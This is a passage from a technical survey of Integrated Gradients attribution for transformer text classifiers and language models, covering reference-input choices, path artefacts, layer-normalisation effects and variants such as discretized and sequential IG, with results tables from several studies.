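Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to the same length, so a padding reference compares a review with filler. In a transformer, an attention mask normally gives padding a weight of zero. IG with a padding reference has to unmask the padding, so the classifier processes a vector it was not trained to use. Any effect measured from this reference mixes the effect of removing the words with the effect of unfamiliar input. By contrast, Liu and Avci's classifier is a convolutional network that pads short comments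 to 100 tokens. Such networks usually have no attention mask, so they process padding during training.

The mask token, [MASK], comes from BERT's pretraining. As Bartička explains, BERT learns language by filling in gaps. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with [MASK], and trains the model to predict the originals. A mask therefore indicates that some word belongs in that position, which differs from having no word there. In "Dull plot, but [MASK] acting", the word "but" already suggests a compliment. Replacing the mask with "wonderful" may change the output only slightly, so the comparison would understate how strongly the word supports the positive class. [MASK] also rarely appears after pretraining, because the labelled texts for fine-tuning contain none.

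The unknown token, [UNK], replaces text that the tokenizer cannot represent. A reference input made of [UNK] tokens compares the review with a text of the same length in a script the tokenizer cannot read. BERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so [UNK] mostly replaces unusual symbols and is rare in training. [UNK] can also carry information. If it mostly replaced emoji in the training data, the classifier may have learned to associate it with informal, enthusiastic reviews.

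A real text from the dataset is the kind of input the model was trained on, and using it as the reference helps explain why one review got a different output from another. But IG compares tokens by position, so it compares the third token of one text with the third token of the other even if one is a verb and the other a comma, and the texts must be cut or padded to the same length. Tokens that match at the same position score zero. Every score also depends on the particular reference text chosen, which is why expected gradients average over many.

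A maximum-entropy input is one for which the model assigns every class the same probability. Scores measured from it show what moved the output from equal probabilities to the model's answer. The definition covers only the output, so the input itself could be familiar or bizarre. For example, a text containing both "wonderful" and "dreadful" might get a probability of 0.5 because the effects of the two words cancel, even though both words carry information.

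Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, don't use a fixed reference input. They start at the real input, change it in small steps so that the predicted probabilities move towards a uniform distribution, and add up the gradients along the way. The scores are complete relative to the input where the search ends, and the predicted probabilities there may not be exactly uniform. They developed and tested the method on image networks, and part of it keeps neighbouring pixels smooth. This has no direct equivalent for words, so the method isn't yet an option for comparing text methods.

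### Do unimportant words have short vectors?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector with a claim about training. Unimportant words, they write, tend to end up with small norms, so in the limit a completely unimportant word would be the zero vector. The formula shows why this would help. With a zero reference, a token's score is $x \cdot \bar g$, where $x$ is its embedding and $\bar g$ the average gradient, so

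$$|\text{score}| \le \|x\|\,\|\bar g\|$$

A short vector limits the score unless the gradient is unusually large. If the words with short vectors are unimportant, IG with a zero reference correctly ranks them low.

The claim is plausible for a network that learns its embeddings from the classification task. BERT instead learns its embeddings by predicting missing words in general text, and fine-tuning usually changes them little. Common tokens tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, but frequency is a poor measure of importance. "The" is common and irrelevant to sentiment, but "not" is also common and can reverse it. An actor's surname is rare, yet it may not affect the classifier's output.

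BERT's architecture weakens the argument further. Before the first layer, BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token embedding and normalises the sum $v$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = g \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers in $v$, and $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors. If $v$ shrinks to a tenth of its size, $v - \mu$ and $\sigma$ both shrink to a tenth, and the result stays the same. Real implementations include a tiny constant that matters only very close to zero. The normalization therefore removes the length of the sum before any attention takes place.

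The effect on IG depends on which vectors move. If the whole sum moves towards zero, the classifier receives practically the same input until the sum is almost zero. More often only the token embedding moves, so a "zero" reference for BERT still contains the position and segment vectors, which the normalisation stretches to ordinary size. A short token embedding lies closer to this reference than a long one, so part of the 2017 argument still holds, but there is no reason to expect this distance to separate important words from unimportant ones.

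Bartička offers some indirect evidence for the norm argument. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. On BERT-base, its top word matched the one annotators rated most strongly in 11.8% of film-review sentences, and multiplying the averaged gradients by the embeddings raised this to 34.1%. Bartička attributes the gain to important words having longer vectors. But the same multiplication lowered the match rate for plain gradients on BERT-base from 14.5% to 11.8%, and it helped them only on the two smallest of four BERT models. Multiplication also turns the score from an average slope into an estimated contribution, and that change alone could explain SmoothGrad's gain.

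### How much the choice matters in practice

The zero vector may still be a good choice even though its justification is doubtful. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei and colleagues compared four references: zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the mean of RoBERTa's input embeddings. They tested them on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The score can be positive or negative, so zero is a neutral output. The texts were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDb reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. They used 300 integration steps, but tried five settings from 50 to 1,000 when measuring the approximation error.

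The baselines had similar comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves on all four datasets. Zeros, padding and the mean were practically tied. [MASK] was consistently the worst on both measures by a small but statistically significant margin, so scores computed with it were slightly less faithful for this model.

[MASK] nevertheless had the lowest approximation error, followed closely by zeros, while padding and the mean were worst. This is possible because scores can add up to the right total and still credit the wrong words. The error is also a fraction of the difference in output between the text and the reference, so a reference whose output is close to the text's looks worse even when its sum is off by the same amount. If the sum is off by 0.01, the error is 2% when the outputs differ by 0.5 and 20% when they differ by 0.05.

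Aghababaei and colleagues' deciding criterion was the model's output for the reference itself, which they wanted near zero. The mask reference gave a fairly constant output at every text length, but zeros gave a lower one. The output for the padding and mean references varied with text length. It peaked for very short texts, fell to its lowest between 10 and 20 tokens, where both references did better than zeros, and then rose to a high level for long texts. A row of 60 padding tokens is therefore not neutral for BERTAgent, and long and short texts have different starting points. The researchers chose zeros, which were among the best on every criterion.

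Bartička's results with BERT models also favour zeros. He used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which annotators rated the sentiment of single words as well as whole sentences. The table shows how often the word with the highest IG score was also the word annotators rated most strongly in the direction of the sentence's label. "Neutral" is an input constructed so that the model gives it a probability of about 0.5, the two-class version of a maximum-entropy reference. IG used 50 steps, and each figure is an average over three trained copies of the model.

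| Model | Zeros | Padding | Mean embedding | Neutral | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.3% | 25.5% | 18.6% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| BERT-medium | 38.1% | 33.8% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| BERT-small | 38.2% | 36.3% | 38.3% | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| BERT-mini | 41.6% | 40.7% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 6.5% |

The choice mattered far more here than for BERTAgent. On BERT-base, explanations using zeros identified the annotators' top word almost three times as often as those using the neutral input. This is a serious problem for the idea that the natural reference is an input that leaves the model undecided, at least when that input is artificial. The gap between zeros and padding on BERT-base is less certain because the padding result varied between the three copies, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The test also measures only plausibility, not whether the explanations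 are faithful to the model.

Bartička also tested three models on Czech news articles, using the news agency's keywords as the correct answers. Padding beat zeros on two of the models, by between 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points. The constructed reference did much better than it had on the film reviews and nearly matched zeros on the largest model, but it was built differently. Because an article can belong to several of the 37 topics at once, Bartička built a text with a probability below 1% for the topic in question, instead of one that produced a neutral prediction.

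Bartička did not test [MASK] with IG but did use it with KernelSHAP, a method that replaces random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the outputs. On the film reviews, padding gave the best top word for two BERT models, [MASK] for one and [UNK] for one, and Bartička saw no pattern. If a benchmark tunes the reference for its own method but uses a default for IG, its method could gain several percentage points from this alone.

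### When a mask token means "nothing here"

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for [MASK] as the IG reference and use it for their diffusion language model, Steerling-8B. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from 0 to 100%, with [MASK], and the model learns to recover them. Steerling-8B has therefore been trained on many texts with most or all of their words missing, and its mask embedding has come to represent "no information at this position".

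Autoregressive models such as GPT and Llama learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and nothing in that training marks a position as empty. According to Madsen and colleagues, these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing text, so the measured change partly reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input. Some autoregressive models have no padding token, and developers often use the end-of-text marker instead, so a reference made of those markers would represent a text that ends repeatedly.

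This is compatible with the BERTAgent experiment, where [MASK] did worst although RoBERTa's pretraining uses masks. RoBERTa only partly meets the condition. Its pretraining hides a small share of the tokens and leaves plenty of context around each gap, whereas an IG reference masks every word. Fine-tuning then adds a new output layer and trains it on complete texts, so nothing in that layer's training determines what agency score it should give a row of masks. By the same logic, [MASK] is a poor fit for ELECTRA, a relative of BERT. As Bartička explains, ELECTRA's main network learns to spot words that a second network has swapped in, and it never receives a mask as input.

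Training on masks also provides only one of the two properties that Madsen and colleagues require. It provides validity, which means that training covered the altered inputs, for texts with some or all words masked. It doesn't provide agreement, which means that the scores predict what happens when someone makes the alteration. By completeness, the IG scores add up to the effect of masking all the words together, but the score for "wonderful" may be far from the effect of masking that word alone. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test something close to agreement, so a reference can have a clear meaning and still do badly on them. Training also covers only the two ends of the IG path, because the points between them are blends of a word and a mask. Madsen and colleagues write that the path runs through states on which the model was trained, but this is true only of the ends.

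Researchers could test this argument by adding masked texts to fine-tuning. If the weakness of [MASK] on BERTAgent comes from fine-tuning without masks, this should remove it. The earlier paper *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* fine-tunes classifiers this way so that masked inputs are normal for them. For such a classifier, [MASK] is a more justified stand-in for missing text than zeros. For an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, zeros did better in the measurements, and for an autoregressive classifier, no single vector is trained to represent missing text.

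### Special tokens and a token as its own reference

Classifiers such as BERT need a classification token at the start and a separator at the end. Aghababaei and colleagues kept both in every reference, along with any padding already in the batch, and Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in their translation system. Because these tokens are the same in the input and the reference, they score exactly zero, and the words share the whole change in output. Keeping the markers makes sense because every real input has them. But the zeros result from this set-up and don't show that the classification token is unimportant. In BERT, the prediction is read from that token's position.

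Bartička removes the scores of the two special tokens after computing them, which can have a different effect. Suppose the output rises by 0.45 and the reference has replaced the special tokens too. If the classification token receives 0.15, the remaining scores sum to 0.30, so the explanation omits a third of the change. The ranking of the words can also differ, because the line from reference to input is different.

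The same forced zero is a serious obstacle when IG is applied inside the model. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG to single layers of BERT-base to measure how much each token contributes to the new vector of a given token, say "acting". One of its references replaces every token's vector with that of "acting", so the scores show what the other tokens add to what "acting" already contains. But "acting" is then its own reference and scores zero, although part of its new vector clearly comes from its old one.

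Suzuki and colleagues fill the gap in two ways. The first copies the word's share of the total from the zero reference. The second uses the word's attention weight on itself, which after rescaling is exactly its share. Suppose "acting" contributes 0.4 of a total of 1.2 when the reference is zeros, and its attention weight on itself is 0.25. The first method gives "acting" a third of the credit, and the second gives it a quarter. In both cases, the missing number comes from a different method rather than from the chosen reference. Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether there is a uniquely correct way to fill the gap.

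They also tested, on 1,700 sentences, whether separate scores for the attention step and the feed-forward step combine into the scores for the whole layer. The reference for the feed-forward step hardly mattered, since switching between the two best options changed the average distance by at most about 0.001, but the reference for attention mattered more. When the whole-layer scores used each token as its own reference, the distance was 0.214 if the attention scores did the same, and 0.239 if they filled in the missing self-score from the zero reference. Part of that advantage is automatic, because two sets of scores that both contain a forced zero for the same token must match there.

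## What goes wrong on the straight line between reference and input?

A good reference input determines only where the line starts. IG computes gradients at points further along the line, which blend each word of the review with a blank. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so only about that many points in its 768-dimensional embedding space correspond to a token. A straight line between two of them almost never passes through a third.

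### Two classifiers that agree on every text

A classifier is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, but IG also uses its gradients at points between them. No text produces these intermediate points, so training doesn't directly constrain the classifier's output there. As a result, IG can give different explanations of two classifiers that behave identically on text.

Suppose a review has two words, each either present (1) or blank (0). Classifier A computes $x_1 x_2^2$ and classifier B computes $x_1^2 x_2$. Both output 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, so they agree on all four possible texts. But when both words are present and the reference is all blanks, IG gives the words scores of 1/3 and 2/3 for classifier A, and 2/3 and 1/3 for classifier B. The difference comes entirely from slopes at points such as (0.5, 0.5), which don't correspond to any text. Both sets of scores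 sum to 1, so the completeness check passes. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out either, because it applies only to networks that agree on every input, including inputs that are not text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance between the points on an IG path and their nearest word embeddings, which they call the word-approximation error. On SST-2 it was 0.302 for BERT, 0.344 for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 0.669 for RoBERTa. These distances confirm that the points are not words, but they don't show that the gradients there are misleading. Sanyal and Ren also correlated the error with a faithfulness measure in nine combinations of model and dataset. The correlations averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, but each used only three values, so they are weak evidence of a link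 between the error and faithfulness.

### Flat stretches

IG is meant to avoid saturation by including gradients from before the output flattens. It also includes gradients from after that point, and these can dominate the result. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tracked the logit along the line for 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. On average, the logit had completed 90% of its change by $\alpha = 0.28$ for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19.

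By completeness, the rest of the line contributes only 10% of the total. Yet the L2 norm of its scores was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. This is possible because large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. When Miglani and colleagues dropped the flat part, a measure of faithfulness based on removing pixels rose from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3 and also rose for the other two networks. In an extreme case from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the gradient at $\alpha = 0.02$ alone provided an excellent explanation for an image.

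All of this evidence comes from images. For text, the closest match is the uneven gradient that Makino and colleagues found along the line.

Using more steps estimates the integral along the line more accurately but doesn't change the line itself. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that the numerical error levelled off at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 of its references and 2,048 for the other five, which required 28% as many points as using 2,048 for every reference.

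*IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a prediction among a transformer's layers, avoids the numerical error by crediting each step with the actual change in output over that step. Stretches where the output is flat receive no credit. The changes add up to the correct total even with a single step, so the total can no longer be used to check whether there were enough steps.

### A derivation: scaling the whole embedding into layer normalisation

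In one case the straight line fails completely. The argument below is a derivation from the formula for layer normalisation, not a measurement. It makes four assumptions:

- The reference is a vector of zeros for every token.
- The path scales the whole summed embedding, including the position and segment vectors.
- The sum goes straight into layer normalisation and reaches the classifier by no other route.
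- The small constant in the normalisation is negligible.

Let $x$ stand for the summed embeddings of all tokens. Normalisation removes their length, so for every $\alpha > 0$

$$F(\alpha x) = F(x)$$

The output is constant along the line, so its slope in the direction of $x$ is zero:

$$x \cdot \nabla F(\alpha x) = 0$$

The gradient itself need not be zero, because turning the vector still changes the output. Differentiating the first equation with respect to $x$ gives $\alpha \nabla F(\alpha x) = \nabla F(x)$, and therefore

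$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \nabla F(x)$$

Near the reference, the gradient grows without limit. With $m$ steps at $\alpha = k/m$, the IG score of number $i$ becomes

$$x_i\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

IG thus returns the gradient times the input, multiplied by a harmonic number. That number is 3.60 for 20 steps, 6.28 for 300 and 7.49 for 1,000, and it grows without limit. Adding steps makes the scores larger but doesn't change their ranking.

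The scores also break completeness, because they sum to the harmonic number times $x \cdot \nabla F(x)$, which is zero, instead of $F(x) - F(0)$. Layer normalisation treats each token's vector separately, so the same argument applies to each token, and summing a token's signed scores gives every word in the review a score of zero. The L2 norm gives non-zero scores, but it ranks the words exactly as the norm of a single gradient multiplied by the input would.

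For example, $F = x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ also ignores the length of its input. At (3, 4), the output is 0.6 and the partial derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384. IG gives 1.12 and −1.12 with 10 steps, and 1.99 and −1.99 with 100. Both pairs sum to zero, although the output rises by 0.6 between (0, 0) and (3, 4) if its value at (0, 0) is taken to be 0.

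The change the sum misses happens very close to the reference, where the constant $\epsilon$ affects normalisation. Normalisation divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, and BERT sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a summed embedding is 0.05, the normalised vector reaches 99.98% of its full size by $\alpha = 0.001$. A sum with 1,000 steps takes its first gradient there, so it misses nearly the whole change.

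The derivation does not apply in the more common set-up for BERT, where only the word embeddings shrink, because the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings then changes direction along the line. A non-zero reference such as [MASK] also changes the direction. Applying IG to the output of the normalisation avoids the problem.

Another reason the exact result does not hold for GPT-2 and Llama is that they carry an unnormalised copy of the embedding past each normalisation through a residual connection. Shrinking the embedding therefore changes the size of that copy relative to what the layers add to it. The gradient through the normalised route still grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, until the constant limits it, so a milder form of the problem can remain.

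### Discretized IG: a path from word to word

Sanyal and Ren's repair replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. It starts at the input word and works back to the padding token:

1. List the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary, for example the nearest 500.
2. Choose one neighbour of the current word as an anchor.
3. Keep each number in the anchor's embedding that lies between the current point and the reference. Replace every other number with the current point's value, moved a small step towards the reference.
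4. Use the result as the next point on the path, and search for the next anchor among the neighbours of this one.
5. After the last step, multiply each gradient by the distance to the next point and add up the products.

For example, let the current point be (4, 2), the reference (0, 0) and the anchor (3, 5), with ten steps. The 3 lies between 4 and 0, so it stays. The 5 does not lie between 2 and 0, so it becomes 2 − 2/10 = 1.8. The next point is (3, 1.8), which no longer matches the anchor word. Points on real paths also fail to match real words exactly. On SST-2, the "greedy" version, which picks the anchor that needs the least adjustment, reduced the word-approximation error for BERT only from 0.302 to 0.249.

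Sanyal and Ren tested three classifiers on three sets of film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness, measured with the top 20% of words removed (higher is better), and then sufficiency, measured with only those words kept (lower is better). The last column shows the greedy version.

| Dataset and model | GradientSHAP | IG | Discretized IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.216 / 0.308 | 0.248 / 0.275 | 0.310 / 0.237 |
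| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.168 / 0.347 | 0.222 / 0.250 | 0.218 / 0.215 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.225 / 0.333 | 0.237 / 0.396 | 0.292 / 0.374 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.185 / 0.154 | 0.182 / 0.224 | 0.319 / 0.133 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 0.129 / 0.196 | 0.226 / 0.084 | 0.198 / 0.100 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.190 / 0.255 | 0.107 / 0.295 | 0.221 / 0.240 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.156 / 0.270 | 0.208 / 0.189 | 0.257 / 0.184 |
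| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.128 / 0.338 | 0.149 / 0.317 | 0.148 / 0.294 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.235 / 0.388 | 0.203 / 0.418 | 0.267 / 0.416 |

Sanyal and Ren overstate their result when they report that their method, discretized IG, does best on all measures in eight of the nine settings. The gains are clear on DistilBERT, but on RoBERTa, IG's comprehensiveness is as good or better. On BERT, GradientSHAP has better sufficiency than discretized IG on two datasets, and the plain gradient multiplied by the input does on all three.

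It is also unclear whether choosing anchors carefully produces the gains. In one test, Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary and measured log-odds, the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class after masking the top words (more negative is better). For DistilBERT on IMDb, IG scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of the method −0.878. Random anchors thus gave about 90% of the improvement on IMDb and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Perhaps any nearby word is good enough, or perhaps the benefit comes from another property of the crooked path.

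Discretized IG is still a path method, so completeness holds in theory, but its numerical error can grow as steps are added. Between 10 and 300 steps on DistilBERT, IG's error fell from 8.1% to 0.7%, while that of discretized IG rose from 2.3% to 11.0%. Extra steps make discretized IG's path longer instead of sampling the same path more finely. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between the existing points, and three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% at 30 steps. The midpoints lie slightly further from word embeddings, and log-odds became slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181.

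### Sequential IG: one word at a time

Even if a path is made of real words, moving every word of "Dull plot, but wonderful acting" at once may create intermediate sentences that are nonsense or have a different meaning. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. For each word, the reference is the original text with that word masked, and ordinary IG runs along the straight line between the two texts. The method adds up the scores across each word's embedding dimensions, then divides all the word scores by their norm.

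Completeness now holds for each word separately. Before the final division, the score of word $i$ is

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This is exactly the effect of masking the word, which can be measured by running the classifier on the masked text. For a 25-word text, that takes 26 forward passes, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 gradients to approximate the same numbers. Dividing by the norm doesn't change the ranking. Enguehard did not compare Sequential IG with masking one word at a time, so the experiments can't show whether the gradients add anything.

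If each word is scored by masking it alone, the scores no longer sum to the effect of masking the whole text. In the toy classifier that multiplies −1 for "not" by −1 for "bad", masking either word lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two scores total 2, but masking both words lowers the output by only 1. With redundant words, the total is too low. If either of two compliments is enough for a positive label, masking one changes nothing, so both score zero. For BERT on SST-2, the average gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG.

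Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's experiment with two reference tokens. Each cell gives comprehensiveness with padding and then with [MASK].

| Dataset and model | GradientSHAP | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.191 / 0.303 | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.466 / 0.473 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.146 / 0.261 | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.398 / 0.440 |
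| SST-2, BERT | 0.146 / 0.219 | 0.235 / 0.345 | 0.292 / 0.287 | 0.393 / 0.392 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.117 / 0.289 | 0.186 / 0.534 | 0.297 / 0.304 | 0.585 / 0.564 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 0.110 / 0.204 | 0.169 / 0.441 | 0.187 / 0.186 | 0.291 / 0.404 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.088 / 0.172 | 0.117 / 0.302 | 0.192 / 0.207 | 0.352 / 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.147 / 0.237 | 0.208 / 0.341 | 0.257 / 0.273 | 0.378 / 0.331 |
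| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.103 / 0.194 | 0.151 / 0.354 | 0.153 / 0.223 | 0.318 / 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.161 / 0.204 | 0.201 / 0.307 | 0.267 / 0.293 | 0.360 / 0.390 |

Sequential IG is ahead in all nine settings when the reference token is padding and in seven when it is [MASK]. More surprisingly, discretized IG beats IG every time with padding and loses to it every time with [MASK]. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren believed.

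The log-odds figures in the padding and [MASK] results are not comparable, because the token that replaced removed words probably differed. The gradient multiplied by the input uses no reference, yet its log-odds for BERT on IMDb was −0.654 in the padding results and −0.291 in the [MASK] results. But its comprehensiveness never differed by more than 0.009 between the two sets, so the reversal in the table looks real. This reversal conflicts with the BERTAgent experiment, in which [MASK] was slightly worse than padding, so the better reference seems to depend on the model or the task.

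GradientSHAP scored below IG in all 18 comparisons. It had beaten IG on comprehensiveness in three of nine settings in Sanyal and Ren's results, which used the same model types and datasets. For BERT on IMDb with padding, GradientSHAP scored 0.190 in Sanyal and Ren's experiment and 0.088 in Enguehard's, while IG's scores were close, at 0.107 and 0.117. A new method that scored 0.15 would therefore rank below GradientSHAP in Sanyal and Ren's results but well above it in Enguehard's.

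Sequential IG takes longer on longer texts. For BERT, it took about five days on one graphics card to process 2,000 IMDb reviews. Using fewer steps reduces the running time. On SST-2, sequential IG with 10 steps gave BERT a comprehensiveness of 0.373, compared with 0.352 for IG with 250 steps, which takes about as long for a 25-word sentence. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* later found little gain from sequential IG on RoBERTa.

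### Uniform discretized IG: two changes at once

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, keep Sanyal and Ren's anchor words but choose them differently. They place equally spaced points on the straight line, look for an anchor word near each point, and then adjust the anchors as Sanyal and Ren do. Because each search starts on the line, the path stays close to it. They also replace the padding reference with [MASK].

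The table lists comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency. The last two rows come from a BERT model that marks where the answer to a question begins and ends in a passage, with the top 50% of tokens masked instead of 20%.

| Dataset and model | IG | Discretized IG | Uniform discretized IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.248 / 0.275 | 0.301 / 0.238 | 0.389 / 0.165 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.237 / 0.396 | 0.293 / 0.371 | 0.293 / 0.342 |
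| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.209 / 0.166 | 0.218 / 0.174 | 0.365 / 0.133 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.145 / 0.357 | 0.141 / 0.321 | 0.191 / 0.314 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 / 0.190 | 0.245 / 0.193 | 0.273 / 0.191 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 / 0.401 | 0.233 / 0.416 | 0.280 / 0.409 |
| SQuAD, start of answer | 0.732 / 0.472 | 0.724 / 0.523 | 0.742 / 0.446 |
| SQuAD, end of answer | 0.738 / 0.491 | 0.735 / 0.531 | 0.751 / 0.468 |

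The new method scores best in most cells, but the comparison with IG is unfair. IG's SST-2 figures are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding as the reference, so the comparison changes both the path and the reference. In Enguehard's results, IG with [MASK] as the reference and an ordinary straight line reached 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT on SST-2, well above the 0.389 and 0.293 of uniform discretized IG. These figures are probably comparable, because Enguehard's padding results for IG almost match Sanyal and Ren's. The new reference could therefore account for the whole improvement, and the new path might even make the scores worse.

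The method also takes six times as long as IG when both use 30 steps. With only 10 steps it takes as long as IG with 60, and it still had higher comprehensiveness for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.285 against 0.242). Its median completeness errors are between 15% and 31%, far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured even larger errors for discretized IG, from 30% to 110%. Their 33% for DistilBERT on SST-2 is hard to reconcile with the 3.7% that Sanyal and Ren reported for the same type of model with the same number of inserted midpoints.

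### A path through predictions

FRInGe (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) moves from the real input towards a uniform prediction. It addresses flat stretches rather than gaps between words, and spaces its steps by how much the predicted probabilities change. The square roots of the probabilities always lie on a sphere of radius 1, and FRInGe follows the shortest arc on that sphere between the two predictions. If a two-class model starts with a probability of 0.95 for one class, the target halfway to 0.50 is 0.77.

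Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe only on image classifiers (Inception-v3, VGG-19 and four ResNets). They compared it with ten other methods, including IG and expected gradients. They measured whether the sizes of the scores match the change in the model's confidence as pixels are restored, and FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. A method that gradually blurs the image did better than FRInGe on two measures that depend mainly on the ranking of pixels.

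Versions of FRInGe without the smoothing of neighbouring pixels, which doesn't carry over to text, performed worse. The method also doesn't keep the intermediate points close to words, so a text version could avoid saturation and still collect gradients at points that don't correspond to any text.

### Does the line fail on large language models?

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, conclude that IG performs poorly on large language models. They tested six models on predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and of an English translation from German (IWSLT2017), using 1,000 texts per task. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors, measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, and combined the three results. Each cell gives the LAMBADA result and then the translation result, and more negative is better. Fisher Scope,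 one of their own methods, needs a single backward pass and measures how strongly each token affects the whole predicted distribution.

| Model | Random | IG | Gradient × input | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.30 | −1.19 / −1.04 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.32 / −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.19 | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.17 / −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.25 | −1.71 / −1.36 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.77 / −1.38 |
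| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.20 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.41 / −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 / −0.41 | −0.69 / −0.87 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −1.67 / −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 / −0.18 | −1.50 / −1.34 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

The results are more mixed than the conclusion. IG was clearly worse than a single gradient multiplied by the input in six settings, within 0.01 of it in five, and better in one, Gemma-3 4B on translation, where IG beat every other method tested. The Gemma results also depend on how tokens are removed. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, IG and gradient times input were within 0.01 of each other on both Gemma models, but IG was still behind by 0.19 or more on both Llama models. The safest reading is that IG did badly on Llama and that its 20 gradients did no better than a single gradient on Qwen.

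To find the cause, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients along the line for an example in which Llama-3.2 1B should connect "Columbia" with "liberal". Near the zero reference, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of its content. Halfway along the line, function words such as "and" often scored highest. IG's final scores favoured the early tokens and obscured "Columbia".

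Layer normalisation may also explain the large gradients. These models have no position vectors in their embeddings, so scaling the embeddings towards zero scales the whole input to the first normalisation. The near-ties on Qwen also fit the derivation, which predicts the same ranking for IG and gradient times input. But the residual connections rule out an exact match, and the two methods could have equal averages with different rankings.

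The diagnosis is based on one sentence and one model, and the tests used one version of IG, with a zero reference, 20 steps and the L2 norm. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses far more steps, 500 to 1,000, but more steps would also sample more of the distorted region near zero. The location of that region matters for any repair. On images, the useful gradients were at the start of the line, and the flat end added noise. In the Llama example, the start was the worst part, so keeping only the early gradients, as Miglani and colleagues propose, could make the explanation worse.

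## How does GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values, and when does it miss them?

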